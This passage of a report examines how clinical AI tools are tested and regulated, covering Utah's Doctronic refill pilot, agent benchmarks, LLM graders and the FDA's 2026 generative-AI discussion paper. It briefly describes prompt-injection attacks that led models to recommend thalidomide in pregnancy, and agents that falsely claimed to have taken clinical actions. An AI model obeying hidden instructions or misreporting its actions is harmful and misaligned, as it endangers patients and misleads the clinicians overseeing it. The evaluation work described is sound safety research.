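The data have two weaknesses. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. If the five months covered 250 requests, the rate at which physicians disagree with recommended renewals could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 14%.

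The other weakness would remain even with a large sample and independent reviewers. Physicians used the information the software had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. Suppose a woman who takes metformin learned last month that she has severe kidney disease, which can make the drug dangerous. She doesn't mention it, and Surescripts shows only that she collected her tablets. The software recommends renewal, the physician agrees, and the case counts as a success.

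Her medical record would show the problem. The state's memo acknowledges that such records are most useful in chronic disease, which the pilot covers. But it recommends only encouraging patients to share them, because requiring this would exclude some people without a regular doctor. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults don't have one. The memo also argues that doctors working through a queue of refill requests often do little review of recent tests.

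That second argument has some merit. A refusal can also hurt someone who then runs out of blood pressure tablets. But the pilot has no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the software is more or less careful than the practice it would replace. The state could find out by giving the same requests to clinicians who handle refills in the usual way, then having other physicians judge both sets of decisions using the full record.

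### Security testing

Outside security testers examined the company's chatbot and found what the state called potential vulnerabilities "under adversarial usage". The state replied that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and that the software cannot dispense controlled substances.

The first part of that reply concerns ordinary performance, but the testers were asking what a determined user could achieve. The second part is stronger, because a fixed block on opioids holds even if someone gets the model to approve them. The block doesn't protect against a patient who lies to get another drug on the list. For instance, a man who has developed bleeding may hide it because he fears losing a medicine that prevents strokes. He doesn't need a clever attack to deceive the software, and a human doctor might believe him too.

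### Fixed rules and measured agreement

UpDoc limits what its language model can decide. In Utah, the software makes the clinical judgement, and the state relies on measured agreement and gradually reduced supervision to control the risk.

| | UpDoc | Doctronic in Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule for the decision | The patient's clinician | The company, within the state's drug list |
| Largest direct effect of one error | By default, a 20% change in dose | Up to 90 days of a drug the patient should not take |
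| Human check | A clinician sets the plan and can review the log | A physician reviews every decision, later a sample |
| Published performance figures | None | Agreement with company physicians |
| Main gap | Mistakes in conversation | Facts missing from both the software's and the physician's view |

UpDoc's limits work even when the model fails in a way nobody predicted, but its approach only suits tasks that a doctor can write down as a rule. That includes insulin titration but not deciding whether a patient's new dizziness comes from a blood pressure drug. Utah's approach can cover that kind of decision, but it needs far more than 250 reviewed patients, and better follow-up.

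The approaches also overlap. Utah's drug list and its ban on dose changes are fixed limits, and the memo's proposed questions about bleeding would replace some of the model's judgement with a rule. UpDoc could borrow from Utah by having people check a sample of conversations against what the software recorded. There is no published evidence that patients using either product end up healthier than they would under ordinary care.

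Utah has applied some lessons to its newer pilots. Nolla Health, whose app began prescribing acne creams and gels in October 2026, met with the licensing board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees its reviews. August AI, which plans to refill medicines for chronic conditions, needs written approval before it can reduce human oversight, HealthDay reports. In October, Doctronic's pilot still required a physician to approve every renewal, according to the Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026).

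Findings from the supervised phases may no longer hold after Doctronic updates its model. Doctronic proposes to keep training the software on clinical outcomes, but the agreement does not restart physician review when the model changes. TechTarget reports that Mello warned of this "scope creep", in which a vendor alters an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach a flawed regulatory playbook, and he has argued for licensing clinical AI instead. A simpler first step would be to send each new version of Doctronic's model back to Phase 1.

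## Testing a clinical agent's sequence of actions

UpDoc's software can only adjust an insulin dose, and Doctronic's can only renew a prescription or refer the request to a physician. A more general agent might prepare a hospital patient for discharge by reading the notes, checking blood results, stopping one drug, ordering another and booking a follow-up visit. Testers have to examine the whole sequence, because a mistake at any step can reach the patient.

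### How errors build up

Each action a clinical agent takes changes what it works with next. If the agent records a child's weight of 40 pounds as 40 kilograms, every dose it later calculates from that weight will be more than twice the correct dose. Its tools can also fail. For example, a pharmacy system might accept an order but time out before confirming it, and an agent that tries again would order the drug twice. Some actions can't be undone, since staff can cancel a drug order only until a nurse gives the drug. An agent can also reach the right diagnosis by the end of a hospital stay after delaying an urgent treatment on the first day.

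Low error rates add up over many steps. Suppose each step succeeds 98% of the time, whatever happens at the others:

chance that all 10 steps succeed = 0.98¹⁰ = 0.82

chance that all 20 steps succeed = 0.98²⁰ = 0.67

A check after each step helps a lot. If the check catches four in five errors and someone corrects those, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and all ten steps succeed about 96% of the time.

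Errors at different steps are unlikely to be independent, because they tend to cluster in difficult cases. Suppose the agent makes no errors with four-fifths of patients but gets only 90% of steps right with the rest. Its average is still 98% per step, and it gets all ten steps right for 87% of patients, compared with 82% if errors were independent. But about two-thirds of the difficult cases contain at least one error. One error can also cause others, as the wrong weight does. The check may not be independent either, since a second copy of the same model will probably misread the same ambiguous note.

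### MedAgentBench

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated health record for testing agents. It holds 785,207 entries for 100 real Stanford patients, with identifying details removed. The entries are in FHIR, a standard format that hospital systems use to exchange data. Two physicians wrote 300 tasks in ten categories, including finding a test result, recording a blood pressure, and ordering a test, a referral or a drug. The agent has at most eight rounds, and in each one it can request data, submit an order or finish.

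In one task, the agent must check a patient's potassium and, if it is below 3.5, order 10 units of replacement for every 0.1 below that level. After looking up the result, the agent should order 40 units for a patient at 3.1 and nothing for a patient at 3.8.

In half of the tasks, the agent must provide information, and the grader compares its answer with a reference answer. The other half require an action, and the grader uses fixed rules to check the content of any order. The score is the share of tasks the agent completes in one attempt. Jiang and colleagues allowed only one attempt because a single wrong action can have serious consequences in health care.

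The best model in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69.7%. *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest comparison, in which researchers at Actava AI tested their own medical model against others. Their model scored 94.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.3% and GPT-5.5 89.4%. Actava's lead over Claude is about one task in 300.

High scores on this kind of test can be misleading. *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) audited the 300 original tasks and 300 from a second version. An agent that did nothing passed 41.7% of the 600 tasks, largely because many of the patients needed no action. One grader also misclassified 4 of the 30 cases in its category because it used the current date instead of the date in the simulated record.

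The researchers, who work for the company Centific, fixed these faults and removed many of the cases that needed no action. They also reported the two kinds of case separately:

| Agent | All 508 tasks | Action needed (463) | No action needed (45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.1% | 76.5% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.2% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Does nothing | 8.9% | 0% | 100% |

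GPT-4o scored only 4.5 points lower than GPT-5.5 overall, but it failed nearly a third of the cases in which it should not have intervened.

The software that connects a model to its tools, known as a harness, also affects the score. When Mantravadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 through a different harness with the same tools, it passed only about 16% of the tasks they tried. A score for the model alone may not apply to the assembled product, so a hospital has to test the assembled product.

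### A skipped blood test

An agent could order the right dose of potassium without checking the patient's potassium level. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested whether graders detect such errors. She copied correct runs of MedAgentBench tasks and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a missing laboratory check. The benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 runs from which she had deleted the laboratory check.

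Six language models also judged the runs. When they saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs as faulty and could not tell them from faulty runs with the same answer. When they also saw the agent's actions and the data it received, they flagged 7% of the correct runs and recognized most of the faults. Adding the agent's reasoning made them worse at noticing misreported test results, perhaps because they accepted its explanation.

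Together, the models and a rule-based checker with access to the full record caught 97% of the inserted faults. They would probably catch a smaller share in real use, because the checker's rules cover much the same faults that Ghafouri inserted. Only 12 of the 416 faults were in the most harmful category, and no clinician reviewed the categories.

Another limitation of MedAgentBench is that its simulated record confirms orders without saving them. If an agent orders potassium and then checks the medication list, the order isn't there. The benchmark therefore can't test how an agent handles the results of its own actions.

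### Longer tasks and repeated runs

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with MedAgentBench, is a harder test in which the record does save orders and graders inspect it afterwards. Its 100 tasks come from electronic consultations at Stanford, as do the cases in the NOHARM benchmark, and need an average of 27 tool calls each. The tasks contain 670 checkpoints in total, such as finding a key result or placing the right order.

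The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of tasks in a single run. This is roughly compatible with its much higher score of 89.4% on MedAgentBench. Tasks here have 6.7 checkpoints on average, and a model that passed each one independently 89.4% of the time would complete about 47% of tasks. The close match is partly luck, since the two benchmarks use different tasks and graders.

Over three runs, GPT-5.5 completed 28% of tasks every time and about 57% at least once. If every task had been equally difficult and the runs independent, those figures would have been about 10% and 85%. The model evidently succeeds consistently at some tasks and fails consistently at others. It completed about 29% of tasks in some runs but not others, which is a particular problem for a hospital because one successful test of such a task is weak evidence that the model will succeed with the next patient.

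About half of the failed checkpoints, averaged across 12 models, involved clinical reasoning. In the two strongest models, the reasoning was usually incomplete rather than wrong. When these models failed to carry out an action, they had usually written the right plan in a note but never placed the order. A doctor who relied on such a note would think treatment was under way. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) reports a similar fault in agents that talk to patients, some of which claimed to have taken clinical actions when they had not.

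Newer models still diagnose much better than they complete a consultation. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had models question a simulated patient, order tests and record a diagnosis in 333 cases. Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly, but it also asked every required question, used every required tool and respected the limits on its actions in only 29.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% and 24.3% on the same two measures. The stricter score treats one missed question the same as a wrong diagnosis, so it measures how often the work was incomplete rather than how often it was dangerous.

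### The trajectory audit

A trajectory is the full sequence of decisions or actions in a case. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* rates the potential harm of each decision in that sequence. The researchers used 96 cardiology admissions from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from the US research database MIMIC-IV, and 108 teaching cases from the ASCENT benchmark.

The test divides each hospital stay into checkpoints. The first is at admission. Each later day with new results adds another, after the results arrive and before the doctors act on them. At each checkpoint, the system receives the results available so far and its own earlier decisions, but never the doctors' opinions. It then chooses tests, treatments and next steps, and at the last checkpoint it also gives a final diagnosis.

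Raters score each part of a decision for clinical validity and for potential harm, including harm from what it omits. The decision as a whole receives the lowest validity score and the highest harm score of its parts. An invented patient with a heart attack might receive these scores:

| Checkpoint | Decision | Validity (2 acceptable, 0 unacceptable) | Potential harm (0 none, 3 severe) |
|---|---|---|---|
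| Admission | Orders heart tests but omits aspirin | 0 | 3 |
| Day 2 | Adds a pointless thyroid test | 0 | 0 |
| Day 3 | Starts a reasonable drug that carries a bleeding risk | 1 | 2 |
| Final | Diagnoses a heart attack and plans suitable treatment | 2 | 0 |

A score of 2 or 3 for harm makes a decision "potentially unsafe". The final diagnosis here is right, but the patient went through two potentially unsafe decisions to get there. These are the results for cases that ended in an acceptable diagnosis:

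| Source | Checkpoints per case | With a potentially unsafe decision on the way | With an unacceptable decision on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 4.8 | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | 5.8 | 76.2% | 51.0% |
| ASCENT | 2.7 | 39.6% | 24.3% |

Longer cases offer more opportunities for error, which may explain some of the difference between the sources. The set of systems tested also differed, because data rules prevented GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from being run on the MIMIC-IV records. The middle column includes some defensible decisions that carried a risk, like the one on day 3, so its figures are higher than the rate of clear mistakes.

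GPT-5.6 Sol gave an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese hospital cases, but 35.2% of the cases with an acceptable diagnosis included a potentially unsafe decision. Only about 59% of all its cases had an acceptable diagnosis and no potentially unsafe decision. Across the systems tested at that hospital, the most common failure was omitting an urgent action, as in NOHARM.

The audit replays what happened in real cases, so a system's decisions can't alter the patient's course. If the system requests a scan that the real doctors never ordered, it gets no result. The researchers therefore measured risky recommendations, but not injuries or the knock-on effects of following those recommendations.

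### Correcting a system midway

The researchers also tested what happens when someone intervenes. They stopped each case at the system's first serious error and continued it with different kinds of feedback. Clinicians rated the results for 150 errors:

| Feedback | Error resolved at next checkpoint | Error resolved and next decision sound | New, unrelated problem within two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
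| "Reject and reconsider" | 24.8% | 15.0% | 19.7% |
| Explanation of the error, the right action and the reason | 73.6% | 56.0% | 30.2% |

The same explanation worked about as well in ordinary prose as in a structured form. The extra problems after a detailed correction may arise because the advice goes out of date. A correction based on Monday's blood results can be wrong on Tuesday, and the system may keep following it. Even so, 39.6% of the detailed corrections led to a sound next decision with no new problem, compared with at most 15% of the bare rejections.

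These results weaken the earlier calculation, in which a check caught four errors in five and raised the ten-step success rate to 96%, because it assumed that somebody corrected every error the check caught. If detailed feedback resolves 73.6% of the caught errors, the success rate is about 92%. If a bare rejection resolves 24.8%, the rate is 85%, only slightly better than with no check. Both figures leave out the new problems. A hospital that gives staff only a button to reject an agent's decision should therefore expect little benefit from it.

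### Checking the automated judge

A language model that was not among the systems tested scored every decision in the audit. Three people with clinical backgrounds, from a pool of ten, then independently scored all 1,372 decisions in a sample of 300 trajectories. Senior physicians settled the largest disagreements. The researchers based their published rates on these human ratings, weighted to represent all the trajectories.

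The study measured agreement between the judge and the clinicians with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.54 for whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, 0.28 for whether a decision was unacceptable and 0.21 for whether it was potentially unsafe. The judge rated half of all decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians, so the study would have greatly overstated the danger without the human ratings.

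Clinicians also disagreed with each other. When all ten rated the same 50 errors for harm in a pilot study, their agreement was only 0.16 on a related form of kappa. Another panel might therefore have produced quite different rates. The senior physicians were authors of the study and had helped write the rating criteria, although they did not see the judge's scores.

### Which tests carry over to agents

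A hospital can still measure ordinary performance on past cases and in silent deployment, but it learns less from silent deployment when the software is an agent. If the hospital blocks the agent's potassium order, the next blood test reflects what the doctors did, so the agent bases its second decision on the results of their treatment instead of its own. A simulated record can save the agent's order, but it can't show how the patient would have responded. There is no established way to test long sequences of treatment decisions before patients are exposed to them.

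Testers also need to run each case several times. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which tests general-purpose agents, runs each task five times and counts the task as safe only if no attempt crosses a safety boundary. An agent that was safe in 95% of independent attempts would pass only 77% of such tasks. Timing also needs its own score. In *Asclepius* (2026), changes to the software around an agent raised its mean score for critical actions from 2.94 to 3.67 out of 5 and for timeliness from 3.34 to 3.79. Its diagnosis score hardly changed, so a test of diagnosis alone would have missed the improvement.

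To test adversarial robustness, testers can reuse the false details and planted instructions they try on chatbots. But they have to check what the agent does as well as what it writes, and hostile text can also enter through any tool result. The possible damage depends on the agent's permissions. Testers should try to make it order a forbidden drug or open another patient's record, and confirm that the hospital's system blocks the attempt even when the model doesn't. They should also make tools time out or return old results, to check whether the agent detects the problem.

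As with a chatbot, testing an agent can't prove that no dangerous case remains, and an agent has far more cases to search. PhysicianBench agents have 14 tools, so there are more than 10³⁰ possible sequences of 27 tool calls, before counting differences in drugs, doses and patients.

Raters assessing an agent for harmful output can still rate severity and check for omissions. They also need to judge each action by the information the agent had or could have obtained at the time, and to record whether it recovered from its mistakes. *HAS-Bench* (2026), another general test, fails a run on safety if any action was unsafe, even if the agent later corrected it. That rule suits irreversible actions, but it treats an order that the agent cancelled within a minute the same as one that reached the patient. A hospital should count both kinds of order, but separately. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) adds measures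 of verification, conduct boundaries and recovery to three existing benchmarks, including PhysicianBench.

The 2026 review *Agentic AI in medicine* recommends reporting how often harm occurs, how severe it is, under what conditions it arises and how well safeguards reduce it, instead of combining everything into one score. For example, a report on an agent that orders potassium might state that in 3 of 1,000 runs, the agent ordered a dose that could stop the heart of a patient with failing kidneys. It might add that all three errors happened when a kidney test was late, and that blocking orders placed without a recent test prevented them. A hospital could act on these details, which a safety score of 99.7% would omit.

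The evidence for such reports is still thin. Most of the 557 studies in the review used public benchmarks, simulations, old records or small expert evaluations, and researchers assessed safety and process reliability less consistently than task performance. Automated harm ratings also have no settled standard, as the low agreement in the trajectory audit shows.

### Narrow agents with fixed permissions

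A narrow agent may not need all of this testing. Mantravadi and colleagues distinguish between carrying out a standing order and replacing a physician's judgement. Once clinicians have turned a protocol into a checking program, the program can grade any number of runs without further human review. Testers could treat an agent that only replaces potassium much like ordinary software. They would try potassium results just above and below the threshold, a missing result, a wrong unit and two patients with the same name, and repeat the tests after every update.

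The argument is strongest for limits outside the language model, such as a maximum dose or UpDoc's fixed dosing rule. The choices a model makes within those limits are less predictable. Mantravadi and colleagues trained a small model on correct examples and ran each test task four times. The model passed 44.9% of tasks at least once but only 25.5% all four times. The checking program needs testing too, as the date error in MedAgentBench's second version showed.

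Permissions also can't prevent an agent from failing to act. An agent that never orders potassium stays within its permissions, but a patient with dangerously low potassium goes untreated. Even for an agent with the narrowest permissions, the tests have to include enough patients for whom doing nothing is dangerous.

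## The FDA's 2026 proposal to examine generative tools by competency

Chatbots and clinical agents can receive too many different inputs for any company to test them all. Doctors can't be tested on every situation either, so medicine tests a range of skills, supervises new doctors and checks on them later. On August 18, 2026, the FDA suggested a similar approach in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that generate text, speech, images or other content.

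The paper sets no requirements. The FDA says it is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy changes, and does not tell companies what evidence to submit. The agency leaves open whether it already has the legal authority to carry out the paper's ideas. The January 2026 guidance still governs which decision-support software the FDA reviews.

Formal guidance could be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, companies looked to the agency's decisions on individual products to learn what it would accept. The FDA has made few such decisions on generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses it in a regulated way, while Innolitics'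 *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) counts UpDoc's insulin software as a cleared language-model device. The disagreement is understandable because it was UpDoc, not the FDA, that said the software uses a language model.

### Two axes of risk

The FDA would first place each function of a device on two axes. One measures how independently the function acts. It runs from information that doesn't direct the user, through advice to do something specific and actions under a clinician's supervision, to fully autonomous action. The other measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, gives several of the FDA's examples, including these four:

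| Function | Independence | Consequence of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Gives advice | Low |
| Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care | Gives advice | High |
| Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts alone | Lower than for the stroke treatment |
| Starts treatment with a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke | Acts alone | High |

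Advice can therefore be high-risk even though the software takes no action itself. The FDA would also judge an output by its effect in practice, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive.

Conversations are harder to classify because they can change as they go on. A patient might ask what causes heartburn, then mention pain in the left arm, and the tool might tell them to stay home. The FDA would consider how such conversations could realistically develop. It is also considering whether tools for patients should get a higher risk rating, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) compares this with the January guidance, which asks whether a clinician can independently review a recommendation.

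Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, sees a parallel with ISO 14971, the risk management standard, which considers the probability and severity of harm. On this reading, a more independent tool is more likely to cause harm because fewer people are there to catch its mistakes. But independence is only a rough substitute for probability. An autonomous tool that is almost never wrong may hurt fewer patients than a poor advisory tool whose users trust it too much. In the Kenyan clinics, clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice even though they were free to ignore it.

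Covington notes that the grid also does not show whether a function is a device, how much evidence each region would require, or how the regions correspond to the FDA's three device classes.

### The ten elements

A company would then benchmark the device by running large numbers of tests without patients. It would test the finished product, not just the language model. This is sensible because the same model can perform very differently in different software, as GPT-5.5 did on the corrected version of MedAgentBench.

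Innolitics lists ten elements that the company would choose from, depending on the device's use and risk. The right-hand column below compares them with the three kinds of test used so far. The FDA did not make this comparison.

| Element | Examples of what testers would look for | Closest kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| S.1 Recognizing emergencies | Slow escalation, false reassurance, needless referrals | Harmful output |
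| S.2 Staying within scope | Prompt injection, emotional manipulation, drift, over-refusal | Adversarial robustness, with exceptions |
| S.3 Calibration and deferral | False confidence about disputed or outdated facts | Benign performance and harmful output |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge | Errors on guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients | Benign performance |
| E.2 Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early | Benign performance |
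| E.3 Calculation | Wrong doses or units, failure to notice implausible values | Benign performance |
| E.4 Communication | Unclear or coercive language, encouragement of automation bias | Benign performance and harmful output |
| R.1 Reliability | Different answers to repeated or reworded questions | Benign performance |
| R.2 Results by group | Worse results for some accents, dialects or populations | Benign performance |
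| A.1 Agent skills | Unsafe plans, unnoticed tool errors, irreversible steps without a human check | All three |

A company that followed the list would learn much more than it would from an exam score, including whether its chatbot asks the right questions, understands different accents and admits uncertainty.

Resistance to manipulation fits less well under S.2, where the FDA groups it with staying within the tool's intended scope, because an attack can succeed without taking the conversation out of scope. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, hidden instructions made models recommend thalidomide to a pregnant woman with nausea. Nausea in pregnancy is a suitable subject for a medical chatbot, so a grader who checked only the subject would pass the answer. The grader also has to check whether the hidden instructions changed the advice.

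S.2 also combines two faults that call for opposite remedies, obeying hostile instructions and refusing honest questions.

The word "robust" could mislead buyers too. Under R.1, testers would repeat questions, rephrase them, change the order of the information and hold long conversations. None of these variations is meant to deceive the software, so a good R.1 score would be little evidence that it can withstand an attack. The list also has no obvious place for the fictional diseases in Omar and colleagues' tests. Testers could cover them under false confidence (S.3) or gaps in knowledge (E.1), but might leave them out if each team expected the other to include them.

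The proposal addresses harm in several elements, but none of them ranks all the tool's mistakes by severity. Under E.3, a tenfold overdose of a heart drug and a slightly wrong dose of a skin cream would each count as one calculation error unless the company weighted them differently.

### Five ways to confirm the results

Because benchmarks leave out real workflows and patients, the FDA would also want clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five methods, in order of increasing rigor and patient exposure. A voice tool that adjusts insulin, similar to UpDoc's, illustrates them:

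1. **Retrospective evaluation:** the company runs the tool on recordings and records of past patients.
2. **Shadow deployment:** the tool processes live calls between nurses and patients, and its outputs stay hidden from them.
3. **Standardized patient interactions:** trained actors talk to the tool and report blood sugar readings, meals and symptoms.
4. **Clinician adjudication:** clinicians judge how the tool handled real cases, with or without knowing which decisions came from it.
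5. **Prospective study:** patients use the tool and researchers follow what happens to them, sometimes in a randomized trial.

The first two methods suit a sepsis score better than a chatbot. The insulin tool may need to ask whether a patient feels shaky, but a recording can't answer, and the tool can't ask during a shadow deployment without revealing itself. An actor can answer, and can also mumble "fifteen" to test whether the tool records "fifty". But actors follow a script, so they may not reproduce how a frightened patient forgets to mention an important symptom.

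Not every device would need a prospective study. Companies would choose a method and justify it, and Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA wants advice on how they should do so. The choice matters because the Kenyan trial found better notes and plans but no clear effect on patients' recovery. The first four methods could have detected only the better plans.

The FDA also has to decide what a tool's answers should match, and suggests either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice. Digital Health Insights says it is unclear how an average-clinician standard would fit with questions about legal liability, or whether it would reassure patients. The standard might also be easy to pass, since leading models outscored physicians' written plans in the NOHARM study. Comparing a tool with a typical clinician's score also reveals little about how often the tool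 makes fatal mistakes, which are rare.

Lenz considers the five methods reasonable and thinks the harder problem will be deciding how many cases to test and how to analyze them. Her more basic criticism is that the FDA does not discuss how to write a specification for a device whose outputs vary. Engineers normally derive pass marks from a specification of what the device should do. A company can't sensibly choose between pass marks of 90% and 99% on E.2 until it has defined a complete set of questions for a patient with chest pain.

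### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

The most disputed idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before it goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. The agency mentions three forms of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for gradual changes in performance.

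Innolitics strongly supports the trade and considers it the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of the model and one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring covers actual use and can reveal unpredicted failures. The consultancy has a financial interest because it sells this kind of testing, but its argument is reasonable. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model worked much better at some hospitals than at others, and a single study before sale could easily have missed that.

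However, monitoring detects harm after patients have already been exposed to it. Suppose a chatbot handles 10,000 consultations a day and gives advice that causes severe harm in one of every 2,000. That is five patients a day, or 150 in a month. If clinicians review a random 1% of the month's consultations, they will read 3,000 and can expect to find one or two of the harmful ones. There is a 22% chance that they will find none:

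chance of finding none = (1 − 1/2,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

Testing 3,000 equally realistic cases before sale would have been just as likely to reveal the problem, without hurting anyone. Monitoring is therefore a better substitute for evidence that only wide use can supply, such as performance at hundreds of hospitals, than for a basic check on severe harm. Relying on monitoring instead of testing before sale is easier to defend for advice on poison ivy than for starting stroke treatment, and it is safer if the company begins with a few hundred patients.

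Trading lighter requirements before sale for monitoring afterward also depends on whether the FDA can enforce the monitoring. Lenz writes that monitoring may require new legal powers, and that the FDA's device center has been reluctant to make this trade in practice, even though its existing guidance allows it. If the agency relaxed its requirements before sale and a company then monitored poorly, patients would lose some protection and gain little.

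The FDA also asks how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies should share the work. A manufacturer can repeat a benchmark every night, but hospitals and insurers are more likely to have records of patients who came to harm.

### Language models as graders

Benchmarking and monitoring produce large numbers of answers that need grading. The FDA wants companies to set their methods and pass marks in advance, and to use graders who are independent of both the device company and the developer of the underlying model. Innolitics quotes the agency as saying that these expectations would also apply to language models used as graders, and concludes that the FDA would accept such graders if they are independent and qualified.

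That rule would exclude some research setups, such as a John Snow Labs study in which GPT-5 graded the answers and was also one of the models tested. But a separate grader can still be wrong. For example, the automated judge in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* overstated the danger.

Innolitics proposes having people grade 1,000 of 10,000 reports and then training a language model to grade the rest. In an earlier proposal to the FDA, it suggested that engineers and radiologists audit the automated grader and require acceptance rates above 95%. Automated grading would save experts a lot of time, but an overall agreement rate is a poor check when dangerous errors are rare.

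If one report in 200 contains a severe error, the 1,000 reports graded by people contain about five. A language model that approved every report would agree with the people on 995, or 99.5%, while missing all five severe errors. Even a grader that caught all five might have a true detection rate as low as 55%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three, and could then miss about 20 of the 45 severe errors in the other 9,000 reports. A company could get better evidence by giving the grader several hundred reports with known severe errors, including omissions, and reporting its detection rate separately.

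### When the supplier changes the model

Many medical tools run on another company's language model, called a foundation model because developers build many different products on it. If the supplier updates the model, the tool's behavior can change even though its maker has done nothing. For example, the updated model might no longer prompt the user about pregnancy before recommending a drug.

Arnold & Porter says the FDA is considering a range of controls on changes to generative devices. Some changes would only have to be documented in the company's own quality system, while others would need the agency's permission first. A predetermined change control plan could cover changes the company expects, as UpDoc's does for new insulins and languages. Covington adds that the FDA wants to hear about contracts and technical controls that would help companies detect and respond to updates.

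In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a fixed test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced model change. A nightly test could reveal a large change by the next morning, but patients would have used the new model in the meantime, and the test would only detect changes that its questions cover. A contract that lets the medical company keep a fixed version until it has tested the next one gives stronger protection, though the company might spend months on an old version with a known security flaw.

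The FDA also suggests a "Foundation Model Device Master File". A supplier could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about its model, and device companies could refer to that information with the supplier's permission. According to Innolitics, the agency would like the file to cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care, benchmark results by patient group, safeguards, and commitments to announce updates. The file would not count as approval of the model for any use, and each device company would still have to show that its own product works.

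Information about training data would be especially useful because tests of a finished product can miss poisoned data, as Alber and colleagues' study showed. But suppliers may have little reason to volunteer it, and the FDA asks what would make a voluntary file worthwhile. Innolitics thinks suppliers could use the file to attract medical customers. Hospitals would benefit only indirectly, because they could not read it. By contrast, the software's users do receive the source attributes that ONC has proposed dropping.

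### What agents would need

An agent raises the same problems as a chatbot, but it also acts between human checks. The FDA's element A.1 would test whether an agent plans within safe limits, detects when a tool fails and stops for a person before taking an irreversible step. Covington says that the agency proposes no separate framework for agents, and that some of them may not be medical devices. The FDA asks whether agents need extra evaluation and oversight.

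One element out of ten is probably not enough for an agent that can prescribe. Errors in the other nine also matter more when software acts on them, because a wrong unit conversion under E.3 could become a drug order before anyone reads it. Testers would therefore need to apply those nine to the agent's whole sequence of actions as well as to single answers. Clinical confirmation is also harder, because a hospital learns less from the shadow deployment of an agent.

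### What the comments ask for

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. The FDA received more than 500 submissions with competing views (RAPS, *GenAI*). They came from patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

The most detailed business comment is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber represents device manufacturers, foundation model developers, health systems and others. It supports the two axes but says they give companies and reviewers no consistent way to place a device on them, so it asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It also opposes sharp boundaries, because a company might design its product to fall just below a line instead of making it safer.

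The Chamber objects to presuming that patient-facing tools carry higher risk. It argues that a tool that gathers information for a patient's next appointment is very different from one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The Chamber is right that those two tools differ, but the FDA's concern still applies to both if no clinician is there to catch a mistake.

The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks could imply a general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information, choosing treatments and recognizing when to escalate. These tasks overlap heavily with the FDA's elements, so the two sides disagree more about what a pass should mean than about what to test. The Chamber's caution has good support, since models that recognized conditions from a full written case did much worse when members of the public described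 the symptoms.

Provider groups have put more emphasis on technology companies' responsibility, Vaidya reported. Positions in earlier FDA consultations were similar. When the agency asked about monitoring AI devices in use, Healthcare Dive reports, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules. The American Hospital Association has also argued that monitoring of AI devices has gaps and should be based on risk, according to 24x7 Magazine.

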